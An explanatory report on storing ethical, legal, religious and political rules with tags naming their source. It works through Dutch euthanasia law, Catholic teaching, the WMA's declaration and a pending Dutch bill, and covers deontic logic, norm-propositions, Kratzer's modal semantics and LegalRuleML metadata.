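# Provenance-tagged norms: recording which ethical, legal or political source each rule comes from

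## Why a rule's author has to be recorded

A provenance-tagged norm is a rule stored with a record of who issued it and what kind of rule it is. These records let one collection hold both "Dutch law permits this" and "Catholic teaching forbids this" without contradiction. The term is not established, and the idea does not belong to any single field. Legal informatics, the study of law in machine-readable form, provides ways to attach an issuer and a date to a provision. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, provides the formulas. Computer scientists who work on access control (who may open which file) have a logic in which "Alice says that p" is a different formula from p. Philosophers of law have long argued over what makes many rules one system. Researchers also study clashes between rules in normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents under shared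 rules. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno trace that research back to the early 1990s and argue that such systems depend on a plurality of norms and values.

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something, or that defines what counts as what. Its deontic modality is whether it states an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. The source is the person, body, tradition or text that issued the norm, and the source tag is the part of the stored norm that names the source. The source kind is the capacity in which the source issues the norm: law, ethics, religion, professional code or politics. Norms that belong together, usually because they share a source, form a normative system, such as Dutch criminal law or Catholic moral teaching. The encoder is the person or program that turns a source's prose into a formal rule, and some of the problems described below come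 from the encoder rather than the source.

### Four texts on one question

Four texts address whether a Dutch doctor may end the life of a patient who asks for it, or a closely related question, and they match less closely than one would expect.

N1 is Dutch law. Under the Dutch government's *Termination of Life on Request and Assisted Suicide (Review Procedures) Act* (2002), ending a life on request remains a crime, punishable by up to twelve years in prison, but a physician is exempt if he meets six criteria of due care and notifies the municipal pathologist. The text now in force, translated in *Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* from the review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie), requires the physician to be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement.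 He must have informed the patient, and they must have concluded together that there is no reasonable alternative. An independent physician must have seen the patient and written an opinion. The procedure itself must be carried out with due medical care.

Sources differ on whether this amounts to a permission. The Dutch wording of the Penal Code, as reproduced by Internetconsultatie.nl, is "niet strafbaar" (not punishable), while the English version of 2002 has "not be an offence". The Dutch cabinet's *Verbetering van de voorlichting over het levenseinde en euthanasie* (2026) describes the 2002 act as creating a ground for exemption from punishment. A regional news item, Omroep Brabant's *Door Wim van Dijk (81) moet Den Haag praten over soepelere euthanasieregels*, more loosely describes euthanasia as "toegestaan" (allowed) where a doctor finds the suffering unbearable and hopeless. Two members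 of parliament, Jetten and Koekkoek, evidently see a real difference between exemption and permission, because in *Memorie van toelichting* they propose to remove euthanasia by doctors from the Penal Code altogether and leave the 2002 act otherwise as it is.

In both English translations, however, the physician "may" comply with the request if the patient is a minor aged twelve or older, or wrote a declaration before losing the ability to express their will. Filing N1 under "permitted" therefore follows the text for those two groups but is the encoder's interpretation for everyone else.

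N2 is paragraph 2277 of the Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, under which euthanasia is "morally unacceptable" and "must always be forbidden and excluded". The paragraph covers any act or omission that causes death in order to eliminate suffering, whether or not the patient asks to die. Paragraph 2279 accepts painkillers that may shorten a life, provided nobody wills the death as an end or a means.

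N3 comes from the World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of doctors' organisations. In its *Declaration on Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2019), the WMA says it is "firmly opposed" to both practices. The encoder must again decide whether "opposed" amounts to "forbidden". The declaration also says that nobody should force a physician to take part or oblige one to make a referral. That second norm binds employers and legislators, so N3 contains two norms with different addressees.

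N4 is only a proposal, set out in *Wet toetsing levenseindebegeleiding van ouderen op verzoek* (Podt, 2023), a bill from the liberal party D66 on people who consider their life complete. It would exempt from punishment a registered end-of-life counsellor who supplies the means of suicide to a person of seventy-five or older, after at least three conversations with six months between the first and the third. The original version set this period at two months, but D66 lengthened it after the Council of State, which advises on legislation, called it too short (DutchNews.nl, 2023). In a committee report of February 2025, published on the Dutch senate's site (Eerste Kamer, 2025), members of the VVD party asked why a life without value could not count as hopeless and unbearable suffering. If it could, some of the people N4 is meant for would already fall under N1. On 16 December 2025 the Dutch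 government (2025) listed the bill as pending in the lower house, which was waiting for the sponsor to answer the committee's questions. The bill appears not to have come to a vote in 2026.

| Record | Source | Source kind | Whose act | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Dutch government | law | a doctor who ends a life on request | no punishment, given due care and a report |
| N2 | Vatican | religion | anyone who causes death to end suffering | forbidden |
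| N3 | WMA | professional code | doctors; also those who might compel them | opposed; no compulsion |
| N4 | Podt | politics | a counsellor who supplies the means of suicide | no punishment, if the bill becomes law |

So N4 does not answer the question about the doctor, because it concerns a different person and a different act. It is similar enough to the others that a careless encoder would merge it with N1. N1 and N3 also differ slightly in which patients they cover. The WMA defines euthanasia as something done to a patient with decision-making capacity, which leaves out the patient who can no longer decide and whose written declaration the Dutch act accepts.

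### With the tags removed

N1, N2 and N3 overlap on case *a*, in which a Dutch doctor who has met the criteria ends the life of a competent adult who asks, and reports it. If the source tags are deleted, *a* is both permitted and forbidden in the store.

Standard deontic logic cannot hold that pair. It is the traditional formal system for reasoning about norms, and it adds to ordinary propositional logic an operator $O$, where $O(p)$ reads "it is obligatory that p". To forbid p is to oblige its absence, $O(\neg p)$. To permit p, on the usual definition, is not to forbid it, so $P(p)$ abbreviates $\neg O(\neg p)$. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, give the rest. All tautologies hold, and modus ponens applies. If p is a theorem, then so is $O(p)$. Two further axioms govern the operator:

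$$\text{K:}\quad O(p \Rightarrow q) \Rightarrow (O(p) \Rightarrow O(q))$$

$$\text{D:}\quad O(p) \Rightarrow \neg O(\neg p)$$

Under axiom K, if an implication is obligatory and its antecedent is obligatory, then its consequent is obligatory too. Under axiom D, the consistency axiom, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. A three-line derivation shows the problem with storing rules without their sources.

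1. $P(a)$, from N1 read as a permission
2. $O(\neg a)$, from N2
3. $\neg O(\neg a)$, from line 1 by the definition of permission

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Let q be any sentence, such as "every Dutch doctor must own a bicycle". Line 2 gives "$O(\neg a)$ or q", since a disjunction is true if one side is. Line 3 rules out $O(\neg a)$, which leaves q. The same steps prove that no Dutch doctor may own a bicycle. A program that reasons this way can prove any answer, good or bad, even on subjects unrelated to euthanasia.

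Axiom D did no work there, because one of the two norms was a permission. It matters when two duties clash. Suppose a hospital ordered its doctors to carry out every request that meets the criteria, which would be $O(a)$. D turns this into $\neg O(\neg a)$, and line 2 contradicts it as before. (Such an order is what the no-compulsion part of N3 opposes.)

Line 1 is the weakest step. If the encoder had stored N1 strictly, as "the doctor goes unpunished", nothing would follow about whether the act is forbidden, since many people think some wrongs should go unpunished. But strict storage doesn't remove the conflict for the patient with a written declaration. In that case the translated law says "may", the Catechism prohibits the act, and the three lines follow from the wording of the texts.

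Putting the tags back stops the derivation. Each source gets its own operator, $O_{NL}$ for Dutch law and $O_{C}$ for Catholic teaching, so N1 becomes $\neg O_{NL}(\neg a)$ and N2 becomes $O_{C}(\neg a)$. These don't contradict each other, just as money can be owed to the landlord and not to the bank. Axiom D can still hold for each operator separately, so contradictions within a single source can still be detected. Whether a sentence with such a subscript is itself a norm or only a true or false report that a source has one (a norm-proposition) is a separate question. One could also leave the tags off and weaken the logic so that a conflict no longer implies everything, but then the program would have no record of which sources the conflicting rules came from.

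### Conflict inside a system and between systems

Whether N1 and N2 conflict depends on whose definition of conflict is used. Under the ordinary test, two norms conflict if nobody can comply with both. N1 and N2 don't conflict under that test, because a doctor who never performs euthanasia breaks neither. H. Hamner Hill was dissatisfied with this test. In his 1987 taxonomy of normative conflict, which Braga and colleagues summarise, he held that one can conform to a permission either by using it or by leaving it unused. A doctor who uses the permission in N1 violates N2, so the two norms conflict on Hill's account.

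A program built on the ordinary test would find no conflict between N1 and N2, and if it looked for an action that breaks no rule, it would recommend that the doctor decline. It would give the Vatican's answer every time despite looking neutral, because a permission that yields to every prohibition never has any effect.

Hill distinguishes contradiction, collision and competition. In a contradiction, two duties cannot both be fulfilled ($O(a) \wedge O(\neg a)$). In the kind of collision at issue here, the same act is both permitted and prohibited ($P(a) \wedge O(\neg a)$). Competition is conflict between norms from different normative systems. Braga and colleagues describe a collision as functional incompatibility without logical inconsistency, which conflicts with the three-line derivation above unless a permission is more than the absence of a prohibition. In their model it is, since they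 give permissions no truth value and represent them as states in which an agent either uses them or does not.

The conflict between N1 and N2 is competition, but without source tags it looks the same as a collision inside one system, which calls for different treatment. Suppose an encoder reads paragraph 2277 of the Catechism as a ban on whatever brings death closer, and paragraph 2279 as allowing painkillers that do so. These rules collide inside a single source because the encoder made a mistake. The Vatican distinguishes the two cases by what the person intends, and the encoder lost that distinction. The remedy is to encode the text correctly. The conflict between N1 and N2 involves no such mistake. Each text can be in order, and no body has authority to amend both.

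Whether a conflict is a contradiction or competition depends on where one system ends and the next begins. Braga and colleagues mention a soldier who has an obligation to kill and a moral obligation not to. The soldier faces a contradiction if law and morality form one system, and competition if they are separate systems. They leave competition out of their model because they are interested only in conflicts within one system, but competition is the normal case for a store that mixes statutes with catechisms.

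### Collapse

In practice, designers keep a store of norms from implying everything by making one of two conflicting norms give way. If the system then keeps only a bare "forbidden" or "permitted", it has turned the conflicting norms into one unattributed verdict and lost their sources. This report calls that loss of sources "collapse".

A choice of notation can leave out a rule's author. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, define a norm as a set of four things: an agent who holds it, a behaviour, a context and a deontic modality. The agent is in effect a source tag, but their formulas leave it implicit "to simplify notation". This does no harm for their purposes, because they want to track what one person currently believes, such as a sister who said weeks ago that you must not help her cook and now says to help with the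 vegetables. They prove that when two statements about the same behaviour conflict directly, the later one defeats the earlier wherever both apply, which is the right result for a sister who has changed her mind.

The running case can be entered into the same formulas, though Olson and colleagues never suggest doing so. N1 becomes "optional", dated 2002, and the WMA's opposition becomes "impermissible", dated 2019. The later statement wins, so the calculus returns "impermissible" for the Dutch doctor. An international federation's declaration has overridden a Dutch statute only because it is later, and the output doesn't show that there was ever a statute. A designer might have good grounds for letting one source prevail over another and could do so openly with a priority rule, but here nobody chose which source should prevail.

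N4 shows how serious the consequences of a missing tag can be, because without one this rule from a bill looks like law. A paper on the bill from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, notes that even after enactment, assisted suicide would in principle remain punishable outside the listed conditions. Until then, counsellors have no such exemption. A counsellor who relied on the untagged store and supplied the means for a suicide would face up to three years in prison under article 294 of the Penal Code.

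The subscript in $O_{C}$ records who issued the norm. An encoder who also reads it as limiting the norm to Catholics changes the Vatican's teaching. According to paragraph 2261 of the Catechism, the law against murdering the innocent is universally valid, binding "each and everyone, always and everywhere", and paragraph 2277 classes euthanasia as murder. N2 is therefore a claim about what every doctor ought to do, Catholic or not. With correct tags the store is consistent, but the Dutch legislature and the Vatican still disagree about the same doctor.

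## What "according to this source, you ought to" means

The subscript in $O_{C}(\neg a)$ links a prohibition to the Vatican, but the whole formula could be either the prohibition itself with a label attached or a report that the Vatican has issued one. A prohibition is supposed to bind doctors, and many philosophers think it is neither true nor false. A report binds nobody, but it can be true or false, and an encoder can get it wrong.

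### Issuing a rule and reporting one

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of deontic logic, drew this distinction in his book *Norm and Action* (1963), in the chapter *Norms Language and Truth*. His example is the sentence "You may park your car in front of my house". A householder who says this to a visitor may be giving permission, in which case the sentence is neither true nor false. Or he may be describing the parking regulations, in which case he could be mistaken. The proposition that such a regulation exists is a norm-proposition. Von Wright credits the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius with first seeing the ambiguity clearly. In 1941 Hedenius called sentences that lay down the law "genuine" and sentences that describe it "spurious".

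The statement that the visitor may park there is true because a regulation permits it. Von Wright calls this the statement's truth-ground. The reason the regulation exists has to do with the aims of the authority that made it. A source tag records the truth-ground but not those aims. N1's tag identifies the 2002 act but doesn't show whether parliament was right to pass it.

On this account the stored records are norm-propositions, because the encoder has no power to legislate for Dutch doctors or to teach on behalf of the Catholic Church. If the encoder lists five criteria of due care where the statute has six, the record is false, but the law is unchanged.

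Von Wright's account fits N2 less well. He claims only that prescriptions, meaning commands and permissions that an authority gives to someone, lack a truth value. He declines to discuss whether moral norms can be true, and he thinks they hardly count as prescriptions unless morality comes from God. The Vatican holds that morality does come from God, but it presents the ban on euthanasia as a truth it teaches, not a rule it enacted. So the Vatican may itself be reporting a norm, in which case the encoder is recording that report. "Catholic teaching forbids euthanasia" is true either way, so the encoder doesn't have to decide whether moral claims can be true.

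A sentence can also report a norm and issue it at the same time. Von Wright mentions a speaker who reminds someone of an order and, in the same words, gives it again. Similarly, if a hospital copied the WMA's declaration into its staff rules, it would inform staff of the WMA's position and also require them to follow it.

### When one source contradicts itself

Suppose one person orders a servant to open a window and another orders him to leave it shut. In a later chapter, *Deontic Logic*, von Wright argues that both orders can exist, although the servant cannot obey both. He calls this a conflict of wills and finds nothing illogical in it. N2 would conflict in this way with a hospital's order to carry out every request that meets the Dutch criteria.

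If a single master both whips the man forward and holds him back, von Wright thinks the case is different, because we would no longer understand what the master was trying to do. He concludes that contradictory orders cannot coexist within a "corpus", his word for a set of prescriptions from one authority. He admits that logic alone doesn't establish this. The argument rests on an idea about the unity of a rational will. He thinks the argument matters a lot because there would be no logic of norms if no two norms could ever contradict each other.

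A legislature, however, is not much like a single will. Different majorities pass statutes decades apart, and drafters overlook conflicts between them. One bylaw may require the owner of a yard to lock the gate at night while another requires her to leave it open for fire engines. It seems perverse to say that one of these bylaws cannot exist, especially when the owner can be fined under both.

The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave an account in 1973 that copes better with such cases. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, rebuilt it as a formal system. The system keeps the ordinary operators $O$ and $P$ and puts a new operator in front of them. $N_x$ means "it follows from what x has ruled that", so "x obliges p" becomes $N_x O(p)$. Axiom D, the consistency axiom, still holds for $O$, but no such axiom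 holds for $N_x$, and the following is therefore not a theorem:

$$\neg(N_x A \wedge N_x \neg A)$$

An authority can rule inconsistently, which Åqvist calls a "crucial caveat". In that case, "x obliges p" and "x obliges not-p" are both true, because each accurately reports what the source ruled. A store that kept only one of them would misrepresent the source.

The same axioms have a cost, because $N_x$ covers whatever follows from x's rulings as well as what x actually ruled.

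1. $N_x O(p)$ and $N_x O(\neg p)$, the two bylaws
2. $N_x \neg O(\neg p)$, from the first bylaw, because axiom D applies inside the operator
3. $N_x q$ for any q, because x's rulings now contain a contradiction

By this reasoning, the town council has both ordered and forbidden everything, though the tag keeps the problem from spreading to other authorities. An encoder can avoid the problem by recording only what a source contains. If the store also records what a source implies, it needs a way to draw conclusions from inconsistent rules without deriving everything.

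Risto Hilpinen argues that norms and reports don't need separate logics because they differ only as kinds of utterance. Parliament and a law professor can express the same normative proposition, but Parliament makes it true by uttering it in the right circumstances, while the professor's utterance is true because of the norm system it refers to. This view explains how one norm can follow from another even though norms are not statements, an old puzzle known as Jørgensen's problem. But the two bylaws seem to pose a problem for it. If enacting a rule makes a proposition true, the council has made true two propositions that cannot both be true under axiom D. Hilpinen would apparently have to say that one enactment failed, drop the axiom, or say that each proposition is true only relative to the council's rules, which would make it close to a norm-proposition.

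### Silence and permission

Von Wright points out that "You ought not to open the window" has three possible meanings. It can forbid opening the window, permit leaving it closed, or report that nobody has ordered anyone to open it. "The source does not forbid p" likewise reports the absence of a norm, and encoders easily mistake it for a permission.

In Åqvist's system a source strongly permits p if it has ruled that p is permissible, which is $N_x P(p)$. It weakly permits p if nothing it has ruled excludes the permissibility of p, which amounts to saying that it does not oblige not-p. N3, for example, concerns doctors, and the declaration has nothing on the lay counsellor of N4. "The WMA does not forbid the counsellor to supply the means of suicide" is therefore true, and "the WMA permits it" is false. A program that inferred a permission from the silence would credit a doctors' federation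 with supporting assisted suicide by laypeople. (Inconsistent sources give an odd result here. The town council with the two bylaws strongly permits every act and weakly permits none.)

Storing N1 as $\neg O_{NL}(\neg a)$ therefore records at most a weak permission. That is too little for the patient with a written declaration. The translated statute uses "may" in that case, so the record should show that the legislature considered the act and allowed it. This matters because a legislature that had never considered euthanasia would not disagree with the Vatican about it, and there would be no disagreement to preserve.

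Some legal systems have a general rule that whatever they don't forbid is allowed. That rule is itself a norm, so the encoder has to find it in the source before treating silence as permission.

### Speaking from a source's point of view

Lawyers rarely talk in norm-propositions, which state that a norm exists in a legal system. A lawyer advising a Dutch doctor says, "You have to get an independent physician to see the patient first," as if giving an ordinary instruction, though she may think the whole practice wicked. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such statements detached. His example is a meat-eater who warns a vegetarian friend off a dish with meat in it. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) describes them as informative normative statements whose speaker does not convey acceptance of the hearer's point of view, whereas the speaker of a committed statement does.

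Now suppose the lawyer is a Catholic. In the morning she tells the doctor that he will go unpunished if he meets the criteria and reports the death, and in the evening she tells a catechism class that no doctor may ever do such a thing. She hasn't contradicted herself, because her advice to the doctor is detached and what she tells the class is committed. She could still be wrong on either occasion. A detached statement can be inaccurate like any other report, as her advice would be if she forgot the independent physician.

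Carpentier, in *Legal Statements*, puts statements about what the law requires in the form "legally, one ought to". The adverb acts as a source tag, and a program that drops it changes more than the attribution. Ninan (2005), in *Two Puzzles About Deontic Necessity*, argues that simple sentences with "must" have the force of an imperative. One piece of evidence is that speakers cannot comfortably say that something must happen and then add that it won't. "The doctor must refuse, but he won't" sounds odd, whereas "According to the Catechism the doctor must refuse, but he won't" sounds fine. If Ninan is right, a chatbot that shortens "According to the Catechism the doctor must refuse" to "The doctor must refuse" gives an order instead of reporting one.

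McBride analyses detached statements as wide-scope conditionals, in which the "ought" governs the whole conditional. On the natural reading, the vegetarian's friend is saying something like "it ought to be that, if you hold this view, you leave the dish alone". The vegetarian can satisfy that by refusing the dish or by giving up vegetarianism. This is a plausible account of what the friend means, but an encoder should not store N2 in that form, because a doctor who had left the Church would satisfy the conditional automatically, even though the Vatican addresses its ban to him too.

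### "Must" in view of a body of rules

On one account in linguistics, every "must" comes with something like a tag, even when it is unspoken. In *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, Kratzer (1977) argued that "must" and "can" are always relative to a set of premises, as in "in view of what the law provides". In her preliminary definitions, p must be the case in view of a set of premises if they logically imply p, and p can be the case if it is logically compatible with them.

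For N2, the premises are whatever would hold if everyone did as Catholic teaching requires. They include $\neg a$, so in view of them the doctor must refrain. For N1, the premises are what Dutch law requires. These are compatible with a doctor who meets the criteria and ends a life, so in view of Dutch law he can. Both sentences are true together because they have different premises. However, this definition of "can" is broad. The rules of chess are also compatible with euthanasia, so in view of them the doctor can perform it. Kratzer's "can" corresponds to weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, so it doesn't capture the Dutch legislature's explicit decision to permit euthanasia under those criteria.

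Her example of an inconsistent body of rules is a set of legal judgments. One judgment provides p, another provides not-p, and a third provides q, which nobody disputes (it might be that murder is a crime). Under the preliminary definitions this set implies everything, just as the two bylaws did. Kratzer's remedy is to look at all the consistent subsets of the judgments:

$$\varnothing,\ \{p\},\ \{\neg p\},\ \{q\},\ \{p,q\},\ \{\neg p,q\}$$

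Something must be the case if we can extend each of these subsets to a consistent one that implies it. The undisputed $q$ passes because we can add it to any of them without contradiction. The disputed $p$ fails because no consistent subset containing $\neg p$ implies $p$. Something can be the case if at least one subset stays compatible with it however far we consistently extend that subset, and both $p$ and $\neg p$ pass this weaker test. So murder remains a crime, and the disputed matter stays open. This is a sensible way to draw conclusions from a single inconsistent source.

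It is less sensible for several sources at once. Pooling the Catechism with the rules of the hospital that orders its doctors to carry out every qualifying request puts both $a$ and $\neg a$ among the premises, so the doctor may do either. Neither source gives that permission, since the hospital demands the act and the Vatican forbids it. Pooling N1 with N2 makes the prohibition prevail by default, as the ordinary test for conflict did, because Dutch law never requires a doctor to end a life. The pooled premises are therefore consistent and imply $\neg a$. Kratzer's definitions suit a tagged store only if each "in view of" names one source.

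Kratzer later divided the premises into two groups. The facts of the case determine which possibilities are open, and the norms, which she calls an ordering source, rank those possibilities from better to worse. Something must be the case if it holds in all the best possibilities. The ranking helps once somebody has broken a rule. Suppose a Dutch doctor has ended a life without consulting the independent physician. Adding that fact to the requirements of the 2002 act makes the premises inconsistent. With an ordering source, the possibilities in which he notifies the municipal pathologist still rank above those in which he hides what he did, so he must notify the pathologist. The handbook article *Modality* (2011) surveys this approach, in which modal verbs range over possible worlds.

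*Kratzer Semantics*, a critical essay, argues that the formula for "ought" should use "good enough" instead of "best". The choice matters to an encoder when a source has high ideals but modest demands, because "best" turns every ideal into an obligation.

### Whether a report can guide anyone

The main objection to treating tagged norms as reports is that someone can know what they report and still not know how to act. If a doctor at a bedside consults the store and it returns "Dutch law exempts you and Catholic teaching forbids it", he learns the positions of two institutions but might still not know what to do.

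A norm tagged with its source can guide someone who has resolved to follow that source, but it can't supply the resolve. Von Wright gives the example of someone at a party who wants to catch a train and will miss it unless the party breaks up now. That he ought to break it up depends partly on a fact about time and distance and partly on what he wants, though von Wright says he isn't clear exactly how the "ought" relates to the other two. A railway timetable supplies facts of this kind, and it is useful even though it doesn't supply the wish to travel. Similarly, N1 gives definite guidance to a doctor who has resolved to stay within Dutch law: he must inform the patient, consult the independent physician and report the death.

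Storing norms without source tags might not do better. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, grants for the sake of argument that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. He argues that knowing them as facts still does not settle what to do. If he is right, deleting the tag from N2 and storing "euthanasia is forbidden" as a plain truth leaves the question of what to do as open as it was with the tag.

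The objection is stronger when the doctor is committed to two sources that disagree. A devout Catholic who has also sworn to follow his hospital's rules gets two sets of guidance from the store and no way to combine them. A program that acts without a human user is in a similar position, except that its commitments come from whoever built it.

### An "ought" that belongs to no source

That doctor may well ask what he *really* ought to do. He knows the legal and religious answers, so he seems to be asking for something else. Philosophers call this the ought simpliciter, or the "just plain" ought, and disagree about whether it exists.

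David Copp denies that there is an ought simpliciter, meaning an ought that isn't relative to any particular standpoint. He argues, roughly, that ranking morality above self-interest, or the reverse, requires a standard, and that this standard would be another standpoint whose authority needs the same defence. Evan Tiffany likewise holds that we deliberate from many standpoints and that none of them has authority over the rest. In the final draft of *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Derek Baker observes that morally he ought to give to charity and prudentially he ought to invest, and that evidence may require him to doubt a friend whom loyalty requires him to trust. He grants that it is natural to ask what one really ought to do, but he thinks we should reject the thought. His position seems to have softened. In a 2016 conference version he wrote that no coherent notion of an ought simpliciter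 exists, while the abstract of the published chapter allows one coherent notion but objects that it comes with "preposterous" commitments about what people ought to do.

McLeod (2001), in *Just Plain "Ought"*, argues against Copp that an ought independent of every particular framework exists and is useful. He connects this ought with the long effort in ethics to show that morality and prudence are in harmony. Brown (2024), in *On scepticism about ought simpliciter*, attacks an assumption he finds in the sceptics' argument, that judging what one ought to do from some standpoint already commits one to doing it. The Catholic lawyer illustrates why one might doubt this, since she correctly judges what a doctor may do under Dutch law, but the judgment gives her no inclination to help.

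If the sceptics are right, a user who asks what to do, full stop, is asking a question with no answer. The program should list what each source requires. A single verdict would reflect somebody's standpoint, which the program should identify. If McLeod is right, the question has an answer, but the store does not contain it in the form the user wants. Suppose the hospital's ethics board works out what the doctor ought to do, all things considered, and asks the encoder to add it. The new record will read "according to the ethics board, all things considered, the doctor ought to refuse", which is another tagged norm. Even if the board is right, the store records only that this is the board's answer.

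Brown's argument suits tagged norms fairly well, since he agrees that standpoint-relative judgments leave the decision open. But he wants to save the ought simpliciter, so a user who accepts his view would treat the store's reports as material for a further judgment, while a follower of Tiffany would treat them as all the oughts there are. The records can be identical for both users. Uncertainty about which source is right is a separate problem, and even someone who is certain that one of the sources is right can face it.

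### Tagging without relativism

A store can label one norm "according to Catholic teaching" and another "according to Dutch law" without assuming relativism about ethics, though the labels can make it look relativist. Relativism holds that acts are right or wrong only relative to some framework, and that no framework is correct in any further sense. Similarly, a history of astronomy can report that Ptolemy believed the sun goes round the earth and that Copernicus believed it stays still, without implying that the sun's motion depends on whose theory we use.

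Åqvist's system shows why. It contains both plain sentences such as $O(\neg a)$ and attributed ones such as $N_{C} O(\neg a)$, and no axiom leads from either to the other. The Vatican may teach that euthanasia is forbidden when it isn't, and euthanasia might be forbidden without any source having said so. A Catholic can therefore accept every record in the store and add that N2 is true and that the Dutch legislature made a grave mistake. A secular liberal can accept the same records and add the opposite, and a relativist can accept them and add that neither of the other two is right in any further sense.

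The form of the tag does matter. Åqvist endorses a condition from the legal theorist Åke Frändberg, that $O$ and $P$ should mean the same inside an attribution as outside it. With that condition, and with N1 read as a permission, the store attributes $P(a)$ to Dutch law and $O(\neg a)$ to Catholic teaching. The two reports are compatible, but the norms they attribute contradict each other, so the disagreement stays on record. If an encoder instead treats $O_{NL}$ and $O_{C}$ as unrelated symbols, the formulas can't contradict each other, and the store loses the conflict. A believer could then fairly complain that the store has put the Vatican's claim about every doctor into a vocabulary private to the Church.

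Kratzer's account needs similar caution, because her claim that "must" always depends on a body of premises is about the meaning of a word. It does not entail that all bodies of premises are equally good, and one of them might consist of the true principles of morality, if there are any. *Kratzer Semantics* argues that "We must do the right things" is provably necessary within her framework. It presents this as a welcome result but concedes that the result is purely formal and does not determine which things are right.

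## What a tagged rule records

A stored norm is a report about a source, so somebody has to be able to check it. The tag "Dutch law" is too vague for that, because a checker needs to know which article and version the encoder used, whether that version is in force, and who turned its prose into a formula. People who encode legislation have worked on these questions for decades, but catechisms and party programmes have had much less attention.

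The most developed legal format is LegalRuleML, a markup language for rules. OASIS, a technical standards consortium, published the *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* in 2021. LegalRuleML can record most of the fields in the table below. Encoders A and B are invented.

### Ten fields for four texts

| Field | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dutch legislature | Vatican | WMA | Podt |
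| Source kind | law | religion | professional code | politics |
| Deontic modality | exemption from punishment; permission where the text has "may" | prohibition | "opposed", read as a prohibition; ban on compulsion | exemption from punishment |
| Bearer | doctor | anyone | doctors; anyone who might compel them | end-of-life counsellor |
| Jurisdiction | the Netherlands | everyone, as the Vatican claims | doctors everywhere, as the WMA claims | the Netherlands |
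| Text passage | Penal Code, article 293; 2002 act, article 2 | Catechism, paragraph 2277 | declaration of 2019 | bill as revised in 2023 |
| Dates | in force since 1 April 2002 | first published 1992 | adopted October 2019 | pending in December 2025 |
| Status | in force | current teaching | current policy | proposed |
| Strength | defeasible | strict | defeasible | defeasible |
| Encoder | A, from an English translation | A, from the English edition | A, from the English text | B, from the Dutch text |

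The source and the source kind are easy to fill in for N1 to N3. For N4, if the bill passes, the source will change from Podt to the Dutch legislature and the source kind from politics to law. An encoder who edits the existing record would delete the fact that Podt proposed the rule. It is safer to add a second record and link the two, especially as parliament may pass a different text.

The deontic modality is the encoder's interpretation in N1 and N3, so the table keeps some of the original wording beside it.

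The bearer is the person whom the norm obliges, permits or forbids to act. LegalRuleML also has an "auxiliary party", the other person in the relation (the patient in N1). The two norms in N3 have different bearers, so they need separate records. If the encoder keeps them in one record with "doctors" as the bearer, the ban on compulsion no longer applies to hospital boards.

Jurisdiction is harder to record. OASIS defines it as the area or subject matter over which an authority applies its legal power. Gordon, Rotolo and Governatori's *Rules and Norms*, a survey of what a language for legal rules needs, describes it as the limits within which a rule is authoritative and binding. Neither definition suits N2. "Vatican City" is accurate for the Vatican's legal power but not for its teaching. "Catholics" is too narrow, because the paragraph is addressed to everyone. "The whole world" would record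 as fact the claim that Catholic teaching binds a Dutch atheist, which the atheist disputes. The table therefore gives the reach that the source claims. A store of statutes rarely needs to separate claimed reach from actual reach, because courts mostly apply a law to the people within its claimed reach.

The text passage for N1 has two parts. The Penal Code contains the crime and the exemption, and the 2002 act contains the criteria of due care.

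A record of a law needs more than one date. OASIS distinguishes when a norm enters into force, when it begins to have effect and when it applies to the facts of a case. LegalRuleML also has an attribute for the date someone created the record, which is unrelated to the law's own dates.

Status matters most when a norm ends. Gordon and colleagues distinguish abrogation, after which a rule still governs events that happened before, from annulment, which removes a rule as if nobody had ever enacted it. If parliament abrogated the 2002 act, a doctor who had complied with it last year would keep the exemption. Annulment would remove that exemption, though criminal courts would probably resist this because most legal systems bar retroactive punishment. Either way, the encoder cannot delete the record, because someone may need to reason about events from before the norm ended.

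These legal categories fit religious teaching badly. In 2018 Pope Francis replaced paragraph 2267 of the Catechism, which had accepted the death penalty in rare cases, with a text that calls it inadmissible. A record that cites "paragraph 2267" without a date could contain either rule. Repealing a law changes what the law requires, but the Vatican presents its moral teaching as a report of what is already true. On that view, the revision presumably changed what the Catechism says about the death penalty but not whether past executions were moral, so "superseded text" would be a better status for the old paragraph than "repealed".

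Strength is a rule's resistance to exceptions. OASIS takes three grades of strength from defeasible logic, a family of logics in which further information can overturn a conclusion. When the conditions of a strict rule hold, its conclusion always holds. The conclusion of a defeasible rule typically holds unless there is reason to think otherwise. A defeater can block the opposite conclusion but cannot establish its own. N2 is strict because paragraph 2277 has the word "always". Strength can safely rank only norms that share a source. If a program used it to settle conflicts between sources, the Vatican's rule would always override the Dutch legislature's merely because it is worded more emphatically.

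### N1 in LegalRuleML

*A LegalRuleML specialisation for reporting obligations* (Palmirani, 2024) describes the three blocks of a LegalRuleML file. One contains the rules in logical form, another contains metadata such as sources and dates, and a third, the context, links the two.

Most of the metadata elements correspond to a field in the table. `LegalSources` lists the texts. `Authority` names a person or organisation with power over norms, and `Jurisdiction` gives the area or subject matter. In Palmirani's example, the European Parliament has the type "legislature", and this type is the closest thing LegalRuleML has to a source kind. An `Agent` is anyone or anything that can act, including a database or a bot. A `Figure` is an agent in some function, such as senator. A `Role` is the part an agent or figure plays for a particular rule, such as author.

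The other two elements link metadata to rules. An `Association` attaches the same metadata to several rules at once, so the encoder does not have to repeat "the Netherlands" for each. A `Context` gathers whatever applies to a rule in a given situation and specifies the rule in its scope.

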